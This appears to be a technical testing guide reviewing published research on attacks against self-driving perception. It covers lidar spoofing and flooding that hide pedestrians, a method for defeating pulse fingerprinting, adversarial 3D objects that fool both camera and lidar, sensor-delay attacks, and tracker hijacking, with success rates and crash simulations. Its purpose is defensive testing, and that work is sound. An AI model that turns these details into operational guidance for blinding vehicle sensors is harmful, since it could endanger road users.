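An attacker can change the lidar points by putting an object on the target car. Tu and colleagues showed in 2020 that an object on the roof could hide a car from lidar detectors. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues built a common framework for such attacks and reran Tu's method in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025).

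The program starts with a sphere on the roof. It calculates where each laser beam would hit the sphere, adds those points to the scan and runs the detector. It then adjusts the sphere's surface to reduce

Σ IoU(B, B*) · σ(s) + λ · φ(M)

Here B is a predicted box, B* is the true box, and σ(s) is the detector's confidence. The first term falls when the box fits badly or the confidence drops. M is the object's surface and φ measures its roughness, so the second term, weighted by λ, discourages shapes that nobody could make.

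The table gives each detector's relative fall in average precision on KITTI cars, in per cent, with a required 3D overlap of 0.7.

| Detector | Plain sphere | Tu's method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26 | 36 | 44 |
| PointRCNN | 15 | 22 | 35 |
| PV-RCNN | 22 | 7 | 32 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11 | 21 | 30 |
| SECOND | 10 | 13 | 17 |

The plain sphere caused more than half of the damage for three of the five detectors. It did even more in scans from a driving simulator, reducing PV-RCNN's precision by 41% and SECOND's by 47%, slightly more than the optimised shape did. An ordinary roof box or a load of ladders might therefore disrupt detection without an attacker, and a tester should include such loads both as a control and as a safety test.

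The attack also matters less on the road than these losses suggest. When Cheng and colleagues compared boxes only from above, PointPillars lost 23% instead of 44%, and Voxel R-CNN 15% instead of 30%. An object on the roof may distort the estimated height of the box, which matters less to a planner than the box's position on the ground.

To test the simulated attack on a real sensor, the researchers 3D-printed an optimised object, put it on a small car and scanned it with a physical lidar. They report that the attack worked, but the test was small and they give no success rate. The result is evidence that the effect can survive printing, but it doesn't establish how often. The simulation also ignored how strongly the object reflects laser light, which affects what a real lidar records.

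### How a laser adds or removes points

An attacker can spoof a lidar without touching the car. A simple lidar treats any pulse of the right kind of light as an echo if it arrives while the receiver is active. If the attacker's pulse arrives before or instead of the real echo, the lidar computes a false distance. It still places the point in the direction it was scanning, so the attacker can move the point closer or further away along the beam but not sideways.

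To create a false car, the attacker has to time each pulse to match the lidar's firing. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 m. Removing a real car is easier because its points only have to move off its surface, and it doesn't matter much where they go.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces how these attacks developed. In 2015, researchers created false objects by sending a lidar's own pulses back to it, but the objects could not appear closer than the attacker's device. An early removal attack blinded the receiver with a strong continuous beam and hid a metal plate about 40 cm across for less than four seconds. Another put about 200 false points inside a real car's box, where a detector expects none because real points lie on the surface. A later attack created echoes so close to the lidar that its software discarded them, which removed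 about 4,000 points. The attacks that needed precise timing relied on a predictable lidar, and researchers had tested nearly all of them on one model, Velodyne's VLP-16 from 2016.

Sato and colleagues also demonstrated a removal attack that needs no synchronisation. It floods the lidar with rapid pulses, so nearly every measurement picks up a false pulse and the points scatter at random distances. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared for more than 10 seconds from the output of a detector used in Baidu's Apollo driving software.

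### What newer lidars changed

Many lidars made since about 2019 have features that are meant to stop them from interfering with each other but also hinder attackers. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the next one will leave. With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends two pulses for each measurement and accepts an echo only if the gap between them is right. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, lists nine models. The three older ones have neither feature. Five of the newer ones randomise their timing and one, Hesai's XT32, uses fingerprints.

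Randomisation largely prevents an attacker from forming a chosen shape. In simulations by Sato and colleagues, attempts to create a false car succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against five detectors without randomisation, and 16% to 34% on average with it. But the training data mattered as much as the lidar. Even with randomisation, a PointPillars detector trained on nuScenes detected the false car every time, while one trained on Waymo data did so 16% of the time.

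The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as 10 points. This made it easy to fool with scattered false points but made real cars harder to hide. Tuning a detector to resist one of these attacks may weaken it against the other, so testers should always run both.

Randomisation helps less against flooding, because rapid pulses hit the receiver whenever it is active. The table shows the results of the flooding attack on four lidars. The collision figures come from simulations in which Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary car and the attack began 18 m away.

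| Lidar | Protection | Points removed in the attacked area | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 78% | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c | None | 72% | 10 of 10 |
| Helios | Randomised timing | 25% | 10 of 10 |
| XT32 | Fingerprint | 2% | 0 of 10 |

The 25% for Helios is misleadingly low. This lidar has an unusually tall field of view, and the attack removed a much larger share of points in the central part, where other cars appear. Ouster's OS1-32 lost only 28 points because the researchers had no laser of the right wavelength, so this result doesn't show that the lidar resists the attack.

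Fingerprinting looked like the better protection against removal attacks, which hide objects. It cut their success against detectors by 63% on average, but cut the success of creation attacks by only 3%, because about 100 points that matched the fingerprint by chance were often enough to make a detector report a car.

Testers can also use these measurements to cover many scenes without firing a laser in each one. Sato and colleagues measured what share of points the attack removed at each horizontal angle, then removed points from recorded scans with the same probabilities. A developer could do this for its own lidar and run the detector on thousands of altered scans. The test is only as accurate as the laboratory measurements, so the developer should repeat them whenever the lidar or the attack changes.

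### Tests at speed and distance

Until 2025, nobody had shown that spoofing worked on a fast vehicle, and the maximum attack range in earlier physical tests was 15 m. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that keeps a laser aimed at an approaching lidar. On a private road, a person drove a car towards the device at up to 60 km/h while a pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 m in front of the device. The attack began when the car was about 110 m away.

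Flooding hid the pedestrian from Livox's Horizon, a lidar with randomised timing, in at least 96% of measurements at 60 km/h until the car was 20 m away. This is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Higher speeds didn't weaken the attack. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every measurement between 10 and 40 m, so the laser clearly caused the failures. The attack had to remove about 95% of the pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely, so a lidar needs to preserve only a modest share of them to make a difference.

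The researchers then attacked fingerprinting. Firing more random pulses makes it more likely that one will match the fingerprint, so the new attack concentrates them in the moments when the lidar is scanning the target. The attacker needs to know something about the scan timing but not the fingerprint. In the laboratory, the attack removed 96% of points from the XT32, the lidar that had prevented every simulated collision in the earlier study, and all points from Hesai's AT128. A third fingerprinted lidar, Livox's Mid-360, failed even against ordinary flooding. A data sheet that lists fingerprinting is therefore weak evidence that the lidar is protected.

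The new attack's results were less convincing on the road. It succeeded against the AT128 at 60 km/h 100% of the time beyond 40 m, 87% between 30 and 40 m, and 50% between 20 and 30 m. But at 20 to 30 m the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so the 50% success rate is hard to distinguish from ordinary misses. The attack device also sometimes didn't fire because it failed to detect the lidar's light.

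There is even less evidence that spoofing can make a self-driving vehicle crash. Sato and colleagues used a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, with an older lidar that has neither protection. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h when they removed the car's points from the lidar data, and stopped for a false wall at 15 km/h. A human drove in the faster tests, so no test has yet combined high speed, a modern lidar and automated driving. The researchers also assumed a flat, straight road and could not test Waymo's in-house lidars. They informed several companies before publishing, and those companies may have made changes that outsiders can't see.

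### Stronger fingerprints

Adding pulses would make the fingerprint harder to match, but it would also shorten the lidar's range, because eye-safety rules limit the total power and each pulse would have to be weaker. With N pulses per measurement, the lidar reaches roughly 1/√N as far as it would with one. A lidar that reaches 200 m with one pulse would reach about 140 m with two and 100 m with four.

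Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, add a second check to the same pair of pulses. Their lidar chip varies both the gap Δt between the pulses and the ratio r of their strengths, and accepts an echo only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt′ and r′ are the measured values and τ and ε are small tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the trip. An attacker who matches the gap by chance will usually get the ratio wrong.

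With a pedestrian 40 m away, 73% of measurements survived the flooding attack with this check, and none survived without it. That should be more than enough if a detector fails only after losing about 95% of the points. But the researchers only emulated the check, by scanning an indoor scene twice with different laser strengths and processing the recordings afterwards. The chip has yet to run it in real time. They tested only basic flooding, not the attack that defeated earlier fingerprints, and they acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a separate defence.

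A lidar that can't reject the pulses may still be able to detect them. Flooding leaves a cloud of randomly scattered points that rarely occurs in normal driving, and Sato and colleagues recommend that vehicles detect this pattern and slow down. Recovering the hidden scene is harder because the points left after such an attack are close to random noise, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). The method it proposes instead uses the full light signal that the receiver recorded before the lidar reduced it to points.

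Checks on the incoming light may not cover interference with the electronics behind the receiver. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manipulated lidar output with electromagnetic signals instead of a laser. A developer whose lidar rejects every false pulse in an optical test should still test it for electromagnetic interference.

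## Testing whether sensor fusion and tracking correct the error

Sensor fusion can use lidar or radar to correct a false distance from the camera, and a tracker can smooth out an error that lasts only a frame or two. In published tests, fusion with lidar greatly reduced the effect of most attacks on the camera. But fusion can fail when an attack produces matching false readings in two sensors, and tracking can fail when the error grows slowly, so adding random noise to one sensor doesn't test for either failure.

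### The argument for redundancy

The argument that sensor fusion defends against attacks depends on three assumptions: the sensors fail independently, an attacker can reach only one of them, and the fusion rule relies on the correct sensor when they disagree.

Independence matters because it lets a developer multiply failure rates. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss a stopped car in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the car in only 0.01% of frames. If each sensor's miss rate is p and the correlation between the misses is ρ, the share of frames in which both miss the car is

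p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the two sensors' misses have a correlation of 0.1, both sensors miss the car in 0.11% of frames, 11 times as often as if the misses were independent. Fog or darkness can cause some correlation, and an attacker would try to cause more.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states that, as long as one sensor is free from attack, some possible fusion algorithm could rely on it and get the right answer. This doesn't mean that the algorithm in a particular vehicle will do so.

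How easily a tester can check whether fusion corrects the error depends on the fusion design. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a set of rules or a network combines their outputs. The tester can see, for example, that the camera detector placed a car at 60 m and the lidar detector placed it at 50 m. In feature-level fusion, one network merges features from all the sensors and produces a single set of boxes, so the tester has to alter one sensor's data at a time and measure how far the boxes move.

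### How much an unaltered lidar helps

The best evidence for fusion comes from Zhu and colleagues' *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, whose tests included two detectors that combine cameras with lidar, BEVFusion and TransFusion. The table shows the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) when patches covered 10% of each object in the images and the lidar data was unaltered.

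| Detector | Sensors | No attack | New patch for every object and frame | One patch per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 0.479 | 0.110 | 0.240 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 0.714 | 0.495 | 0.677 |
| TransFusion | Cameras and lidar | 0.709 | 0.601 | 0.697 |

With the more realistic reusable patches, one per class, BEVFormer lost half its score and the fusion detectors lost 5% or less. Fusion therefore greatly reduced the patches' effect, though the scores don't measure the remaining position error in metres.

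Of the two fusion detectors, BEVFusion uses both images and lidar to propose where objects might be, while TransFusion makes its first proposals from lidar alone. BEVFusion did worse than TransFusion when Zhu and colleagues altered only the images, and better when they altered only the lidar points. When they altered both, BEVFusion tended to do worse. A detector that relies less on the camera relies more on lidar, so one that resists camera attacks well may be more vulnerable to lidar attacks.

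Fusion also helps against crude lidar spoofing. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, added the lidar points of a false car to recorded scans where the camera showed no car. Three of the four fusion detectors generally accepted the false car in less than 5% of attempts. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

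### When one altered sensor is enough

An attacker who targets only the camera can still defeat some fusion detectors. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six detectors that combine cameras with lidar and one that uses cameras alone. To find the parts of the image where changes did the most harm, they first optimised a pattern for each detector, together with a mask that controlled where the pattern appeared. The optimisation penalised larger masks, so the mask shrank to the most sensitive areas.

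In most of the seven detectors, only the objects themselves were sensitive. In two, the background was too, so a patch on the road could hide nearby cars and pedestrians. Such patches cut these two detectors' mAP from 0.824 to 0.353. Patches attached to a target object worked on all seven, lowering the target's average confidence score from 0.728 to 0.156. The lidar data were correct throughout. These attacks aimed to hide objects, so they don't show how well lidar corrects a displacement.

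The results for radar are less encouraging than those for lidar. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested two detectors and three depth networks that combine camera and radar data. They altered one sensor's data at a time, applying blur or lens distortion to the camera images, or adding, removing or shifting radar points. The strongest vertical motion blur cut the mAP of the detector CRN from 0.473 to 0.354 and multiplied one depth network's average depth error by five.

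Changing the radar data had much less effect. When the radar distances were wrong by 200%, CRN's average translation error rose only from 0.416 to 0.453 m. This suggests that CRN takes little of its distance estimate from the radar. If so, a correct radar reading can't do much to fix a wrong camera estimate. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors often use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera puts a car 10 m too far away, the detector may discard the radar points that show its true position.

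The researchers also conclude that moderate blur is nearly as harmful as strong blur, because the scores stopped falling. But they altered only the front camera's images, so the scores may have levelled off because that camera was already contributing almost nothing while the others still worked.

### One object that misleads both sensors

A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it barely affects lidar. Changing the object's shape affects both the camera and lidar, because it alters the shading in the image and moves the lidar points. Cao and colleagues used this to make road objects that neither sensor's detector would find.

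Cao and colleagues' program starts with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. It renders the object into a recorded image and the matching lidar scan, runs the camera and lidar detectors, and adjusts the object's surface to make it harder for both to find. The program can move the surface by at most 2 cm in each dimension. The researchers attacked detectors from Baidu's Apollo and from Autoware, which both use late fusion. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining the detectors' outputs could have recovered it.

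Each altered object was tested in 100 recorded scenes. The cone and a bench went undetected in all of them, and a child's toy car, large enough to sit in, went undetected in at least 91%. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the optimisation mattered far more than the damage to the shape. The toy car also went undetected about 75% of the time by combinations of detectors it wasn't designed to fool. In a simulator, an Apollo vehicle hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

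The physical evidence is weaker. The researchers scanned a 75 cm cube with a lidar mounted on a real car, and the detector found the altered cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box. They tested both sensors together only with a small cone on a model road, where the attack worked at 18 of 20 positions. The detectors are old, and the attacker needed full access to them. Still, the results refute the premise that sensors always fail independently, and they show that one object can attack both sensors.

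An attacker could also use separate devices to create the same false object in both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated this by adding matching images and lidar points of cars and pedestrians to 400 KITTI scenes, and its system detected 85.5% of the false objects. But the system's detector was PointPillars, which normally reads only lidar points, so the false points alone may have been enough to cause these detections. Such a test needs two controls, one with only the false image and one with only the false points.

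### False points along the camera's line of sight

The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues introduced, needs to alter only the lidar data. A car's box in the camera image doesn't give its distance, so the car could be anywhere inside a pyramid that spreads out from the camera through the edges of the box. The part within the sensor's range is called a frustum. If an attacker adds false lidar points inside the frustum, behind or in front of the real car, the points line up with the car in the image. The fusion algorithm may then place the car at the false points.

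In one example, a real car 25 m away had 238 lidar points on it. When the researchers added 20 false points about 7 m behind it, a fusion detector called Frustum PointNet reported the car at the false points instead of at its true position. This detector allows only one 3D object for each box in the image, so it could not report both positions. The camera was working correctly but gave no warning of the error.

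Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on three lidar detectors and four fusion detectors. For cars 15 to 40 m away, they could create a false object in nearly every case. At 35 m, they could hide about half of the cars from every detector except EPNET. But they counted a car as vulnerable if any combination of distance and number of false points worked. An attacker on the road couldn't try them all, so a tester should also report the success rate for one combination chosen in advance.

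They also used a physical laser and lidar to move a cluster of false points towards and away from a real car. Both devices were stationary, and the lidar was the old VLP-16, whose predictable timing makes it easier to spoof. *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems* (Butcher, 2022) reports that co-author Miroslav Pajic saw little risk of anyone setting up lasers to attack ordinary drivers, but a much greater risk to military vehicles.

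*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) describes a different attack with a similar name, which hides objects from detectors that use lidar alone. Here "frustum" means a narrow wedge of lidar beams. The attack targets the wedges covering the parts of a car that contribute most to its detection. Averaged over thousands of scans, these parts were the edges facing the lidar. Removing or shifting the points in those wedges hid cars while altering 25% to 50% fewer wedges than earlier attacks. In one test, altering 30 wedges was enough to hide every car, compared with the 50 needed when wedges were chosen at random.

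All these tests were digital, and the cars were only 5 to 8 m away. The attack does not change the camera image, so a fusion detector might still find the car. A developer should test whether it does, because the attack shows that a lidar can record many correct points on a car without providing the evidence its detector needs.

### Correct data from the wrong moment

Fusion also assumes that the camera image and the lidar scan show the same moment. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues broke this assumption with an attack called DejaVu, which delays one sensor's data or gives old data a new timestamp. The fusion software then combines measurements from different times. Every measurement is genuine, so a check for unnatural images or false points won't detect the attack.

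Detection depended mainly on lidar. Delaying the lidar data by one frame cut the mAP for cars by up to 88.5%. Tracking depended more on the camera. In a network that detects and tracks objects together, a three-frame camera delay cut the tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. Tracking accuracy falls when the tracker misses an object, reports one that isn't there or confuses one object with another. The researchers tested only one tracking model, so other trackers may depend on their sensors differently.

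The large drop in detection can occur even if the detector still finds most cars, because the score counts a car as missed if its estimated position is too far off. At ten frames per second, a vehicle driving at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m closer to a parked car between frames. If the detector uses the previous scan, it places the parked car 1.4 m too far away. For a car 4.5 m long, this gives an intersection over union of 0.53, which is below KITTI's threshold of 0.7. For an oncoming car at the same speed, the error would be 2.8 m.

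DejaVu requires access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through a maintenance port or a software flaw. A person at the roadside doesn't have this access. Ordinary faults can also delay data, so a developer has good reason to run the test even if such an attack seems unlikely.

### What a tracker removes and what it lets through

A tracker predicts where an object should be, then corrects the prediction using the new measurement:

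new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the tracker reacts to each measurement. A Kalman filter, the usual method, calculates K from the expected errors in the prediction and the measurement. Suppose a simple tracker estimates only the position of a stopped car, with K fixed at 0.2. If one frame puts the car 5 m too far away, the track moves by 1 m, and after five correct frames 0.3 m of the error is left. If every frame is 5 m wrong, the track is 4.5 m wrong after ten frames, or one second at ten frames per second.

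Trackers usually also have a gate, which rejects measurements too far from the prediction. If the difference between measurement and prediction normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a gate that accepts 99% of normal measurements rejects any that differ by more than 1.3 m. This gate blocks the sudden 5 m error. But if the false distance grows by 0.2 m per frame, the difference never exceeds 1 m, so the gate accepts every measurement, and after 2.5 seconds the track is 4.2 m wrong. A tracker that also estimates speed would follow the error more closely and report the stopped car as driving away at about 2 m/s.

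Hallyburton and colleagues tested this with a Kalman filter and a 99% gate. In a simulated motorway scene, the car ahead was travelling at the same speed as the self-driving vehicle. Five sets of false lidar points over one second, each slightly further ahead than the last, made the car seem to accelerate away. A cruise control that followed this track would speed up and close the gap. In another scene, the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections and predicted a collision with a car that wasn't there. These two chosen cases show that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

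Tracking makes simple hiding attacks much harder, because a tracker keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. Suppose a tracker drops an object only after ten missed frames in a row. An attack that hides a car in each frame with an independent 90% chance then has a 35% chance of hiding it throughout any given ten frames. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that attacks aimed only at detection needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking.

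They then designed an attack on the tracker itself, called tracker hijacking. It removes the object's real bounding box and creates another slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to accept as the same object. The track picks up a false velocity and keeps moving that way after the attack stops. The real object may then be too far from its own track for the tracker to match them. Attacking an average of three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that ignored the tracker. These were digital tests on camera video.

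*ControlLoc* (2024) reports that a similar attack works with a printed patch. In outdoor tests that varied the light, the background and the direction of the false movement, the attack succeeded 77.5% of the time on average, and the same errors never occurred without the patch. The attack targets camera perception, so a correct lidar track might still reveal the error. A tester should attack the tracker directly, because attacking a few well-chosen frames can do more harm than a long series of random missed detections.

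### Small shifts in data shared between vehicles

Some research vehicles share sensor data by radio so that each can see past obstacles. The receiving vehicle fuses these data with its own but has no control over how they were produced. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied an attacker who controls one of the vehicles sharing data. Checking the sender's identity does not help, because the attacker's vehicle is a legitimate member of the group.

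The attacker alters the features that its vehicle shares, so that the victim's detector places a nearby car up to 0.5 m from its true position. Each shift is too small for most checks to detect, but the direction stays the same from frame to frame. If a car in the next lane appears to move sideways by 0.1 m per frame, at ten frames per second, the tracker estimates a sideways speed of 1 m/s. After half a second the box is only 0.5 m off, but a model that predicts the car's position three seconds ahead adds another 3 m, far enough to put the car in the victim's lane.

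The abstract reports over 90% success in causing detection errors, but the detailed results range from 75% to 94% across detectors and settings. The attack led to dangerous predictions or reactions, such as unnecessary hard braking, in up to half of the scenarios. In a separate closed-loop simulation, where the victim's reactions changed what happened next, a false lane intrusion caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. An attack that made an approaching car seem to move away raised the collision risk in 40%.

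The attacker had access to the detector but didn't need to know how the victim's tracker or planner worked. The results matter only for vehicles that accept shared data. A developer can compare the same drives with sharing on and off to see whether the shared data do more harm than good.

### What a fusion test has to vary

Researchers have tested fusion much less than single sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few targeted fusion and that real-world testing was limited. So a developer can't rely on published results to cover a design like its own. The table lists what a test should vary at a minimum.

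| What to vary | Settings to compare | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sensor | Camera, lidar and radar, one at a time | Which sensor the boxes follow |
| Sensor condition | Unaltered, attacked and switched off | Whether false data do more harm than no data |
| Agreement | Errors that conflict and errors that match | Whether the system accepts agreement as proof |
| Timing | Each sensor delayed by one or more frames | How far late data move the boxes |
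| Duration | One frame, a constant error and a growing error | What passes through the tracker |

When attacking two sensors at once, the tester should vary the strength of each attack separately. Zhu and colleagues used four strengths for images and four for lidar points, giving 16 combinations. Always raising both together could hide cases where a weak attack on one sensor makes an attack on the other much more effective.

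The tester should record the position error at each stage. If the camera's estimate is 8 m wrong, the fused box 2 m wrong and the track 1.5 m wrong, fusion removed most of the error and tracking removed a little more. If the fused box is still 7 m wrong, the second sensor isn't correcting the distance, even if the detector's mAP is high. Feature-level fusion may not produce a separate camera estimate, so the tester can instead compare results for the same scene with and without lidar data, if the detector can run without lidar.

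The tester should treat speed the same way, because a track's position can be less than a metre off and still lead to a badly wrong prediction. The tester should also record how long the error lasts after the attack stops, since a hijacked track can keep drifting even when every sensor is correct again.

Recorded data are enough for most of these comparisons, but not for testing an object that has to mislead two sensors at once. When Cao and colleagues tested such an object with both physical sensors, they used a miniature version. A developer with a test track could place a full-size one in front of its own cameras and lidar.

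## Testing whether a position error causes a crash

Placing a car 3 m too far away is dangerous if the car has stopped in the self-driving vehicle's lane, but harmless if it is parked across the street. A detector's score counts both errors equally. To tell them apart, a tester needs a closed-loop test, in which the full driving software controls a vehicle and each action changes what the sensors record next. An attack that appears to work on a detector alone can fail in such a test. Stickers that seemed to hide stop signs from a detector never made a simulated vehicle run a stop sign until researchers redesigned them to account for the vehicle's braking distance.

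### Why a detector's score isn't enough

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues attacked Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, two detectors that locate objects with a pair of cameras. For 600 KITTI scenes, they passed the detected boxes to a motion planner, which had to find a path to an area 15 m ahead in the same lane or a neighbouring one. They then checked each path for collisions. Their "safe driving rate" is the share of scenes in which the planner found a path that passed this check. The table shows results in per cent for staying in lane, with average precision for objects of moderate difficulty.

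| Detector and attack | Average precision | Path found | Paths with a collision | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 53.0 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 95.8 |
| DSGN, weakest pixel attack | 14.5 | 96.7 | 0.7 | 96.0 |
| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 38.2 | 96.4 | 1.1 | 95.3 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch anywhere in the image | 37.1 | 81.2 | 1.4 | 80.1 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the vehicle's direction of travel | 35.2 | 57.5 | 4.7 | 54.7 |

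The pixel attack destroyed most of DSGN's precision but had no visible effect on driving. The patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's precision by only three points but cut its safe driving rate by more than 40%. The difference came mainly from where false objects appeared. The pixel attack created many, nearly all beside the road where the car would not drive, while the patch created only a few, some of which blocked the lane. Replacing the roadside texture in example images with road surface made the false roadside objects disappear, which suggests that detailed textures are easier to turn into false objects than plain asphalt.

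Zhang and colleagues' own numbers don't quite support their conclusion that precision and driving safety are decoupled. Under the strongest pixel attack, Stereo R-CNN's collision rate for changes to the right lane rose from 3.3% to 11.3%. Most of the patch's damage also came from scenes in which the planner found no path. The vehicle would probably stop in those scenes, which is a different kind of failure from a collision. The planner also worked from one moment in each scene, with randomly chosen speeds, rather than in a closed loop, so an error could not build up or correct itself as the vehicle moved.

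A better score can still help in choosing a detector. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into a full driving system in the CARLA simulator and found that the nuScenes Detection Score predicted driving performance better than average precision did. They didn't test attacks, though. For models that also plan the driving, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even lower correlation between errors on recorded data and closed-loop performance than earlier studies had. A tester can use scores to decide which attacks to try first, but needs a driving test to judge how dangerous those attacks are.

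### Building the test

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists what a test of whether an attack causes a crash has to model besides the attacked detector: the rest of the driving software, the physical vehicle and the driving scenario. For a position error, a good scenario is one where moving the object a few metres would change what the vehicle should do, such as a stopped car ahead, a car cutting in or a pedestrian beside the lane. The vehicle model needs realistic braking limits and camera positions. The software should be the version that will go into the vehicle, including its tracker, predictor and planner.

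Several simulators usually have to run together. In the framework by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, CARLA produces the sensor data, SUMO moves the other vehicles, and Artery simulates radio messages and keeps all three synchronised. One configuration file sets the weather, sensors, traffic and attack, so a tester can repeat a drive with only the attack changed. The framework can pass its data to outside driving software, but its published evaluation tests only the detector.

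The tester also has to choose whether to insert the attack in the simulated scene or at the detector's output. A patch or object placed in the scene changes size and angle correctly as the vehicle approaches, but the result depends on how realistic the images are. Newer simulators therefore rebuild scenes from recorded drives. NeuroNCAP, one of the benchmarks used in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), puts camera-based planners into collision scenarios rendered this way. Inserting the error at the detector's output takes less computation and lets the tester set its size and duration exactly. But the tester has to take realistic values from an earlier test of the sensor, or the simulation will only show the effect of a made-up attack.

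For each run, the tester should record whether the vehicle collided and at what speed, when it started braking, whether it left its lane and whether it braked hard for no reason. The tester should also record near misses, because collisions are rare. The usual measure of a near miss is time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that is 10 m from a stopped car has a time to collision of one second.

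Each drive with an attack needs a matching drive without it. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which covers mirrors that make a lidar record false objects, reports such a comparison in the CARLA simulator. Autoware stopped for a false car created by a tilted board. When the board was still there but its reflection was switched off, the lidar recorded no false points and the vehicle didn't stop, so the board's presence alone hadn't caused the stop.

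Repeated drives also differ a little without any attack, so *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the deviation seen in a clean drive. It counts an attack as successful only if the extra deviation, averaged over several consecutive steps, exceeds a threshold.

### Attacks that worked at the wrong distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues used this approach to retest published stickers that hide stop signs from camera detectors. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance band. They reproduced those detection rates in a simulator, using a Kalman filter for tracking and a planner from Baidu's Apollo. None of the five combinations of sticker and detector made the vehicle pass the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most effective had a success rate of 71% against its detector.

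That 71% is misleading because it averages nine distance bands, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even a clean sign beyond 20 m. Its average miss rate for the clean sign over the same bands was 66%, so the sticker added only five percentage points.

The stickers also failed at distances where the vehicle could still stop. At 30 mph it needed about 15 m to do so, and between 15 and 20 m another detector, YOLO v3, still found one of the altered signs in 90% of frames, so the tracker had the sign in time. Wang and colleagues then optimised the stickers for the distances from where a detector first finds the sign to where it is too late to brake, and matched the mix of sign sizes to what a camera records on a real approach. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. At 35 mph, the new sticker for YOLO v5 succeeded in all ten runs, but at 25 mph an improved version succeeded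 in only one of ten.

The result also depended on how hard the vehicle braked. With Apollo's tracking settings and a speed of 35 mph, an original sticker caused violations in 20% of runs when the vehicle braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². A vehicle that brakes gently has to recognise the sign from further away, where the sticker works better. Tests should therefore include the gentlest braking that the planner normally uses.

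Older attacks can still cause collisions. A pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt caused them in 47% of simulated runs in its original version and in 82% after it was redesigned. The method may underestimate the effect of attacks, because the simulator dropped each detection at random. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because neighbouring frames look alike, and a tracker drops an object after a long series of misses. The tests covered attacks that hide objects, so they don't show what happens when an object is detected in the wrong position.

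As part of their π-Jack work with ordinary roadside objects, Zheng and colleagues used a simulation to test how false distances affect driving. They ran Autoware with the detector BEVDet in a simulated district of Tokyo. On empty roads, the vehicle made improper lane changes in 63% of cases, braked abruptly in 55%, and left its course and hit something in 24%. With traffic, it hit a vehicle or pedestrian in 42% of cases. The vehicle did none of these things without the attack.

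In one example, a bin made a distant truck seem to be at the roadside, and the vehicle changed lanes to avoid it. In another, a ladder made a building seem to block the road, so the vehicle braked and the car behind hit it. Results were similar at all speeds up to 35 m/s, but failures were less common when the object was in an effective position for less than 100 ms.

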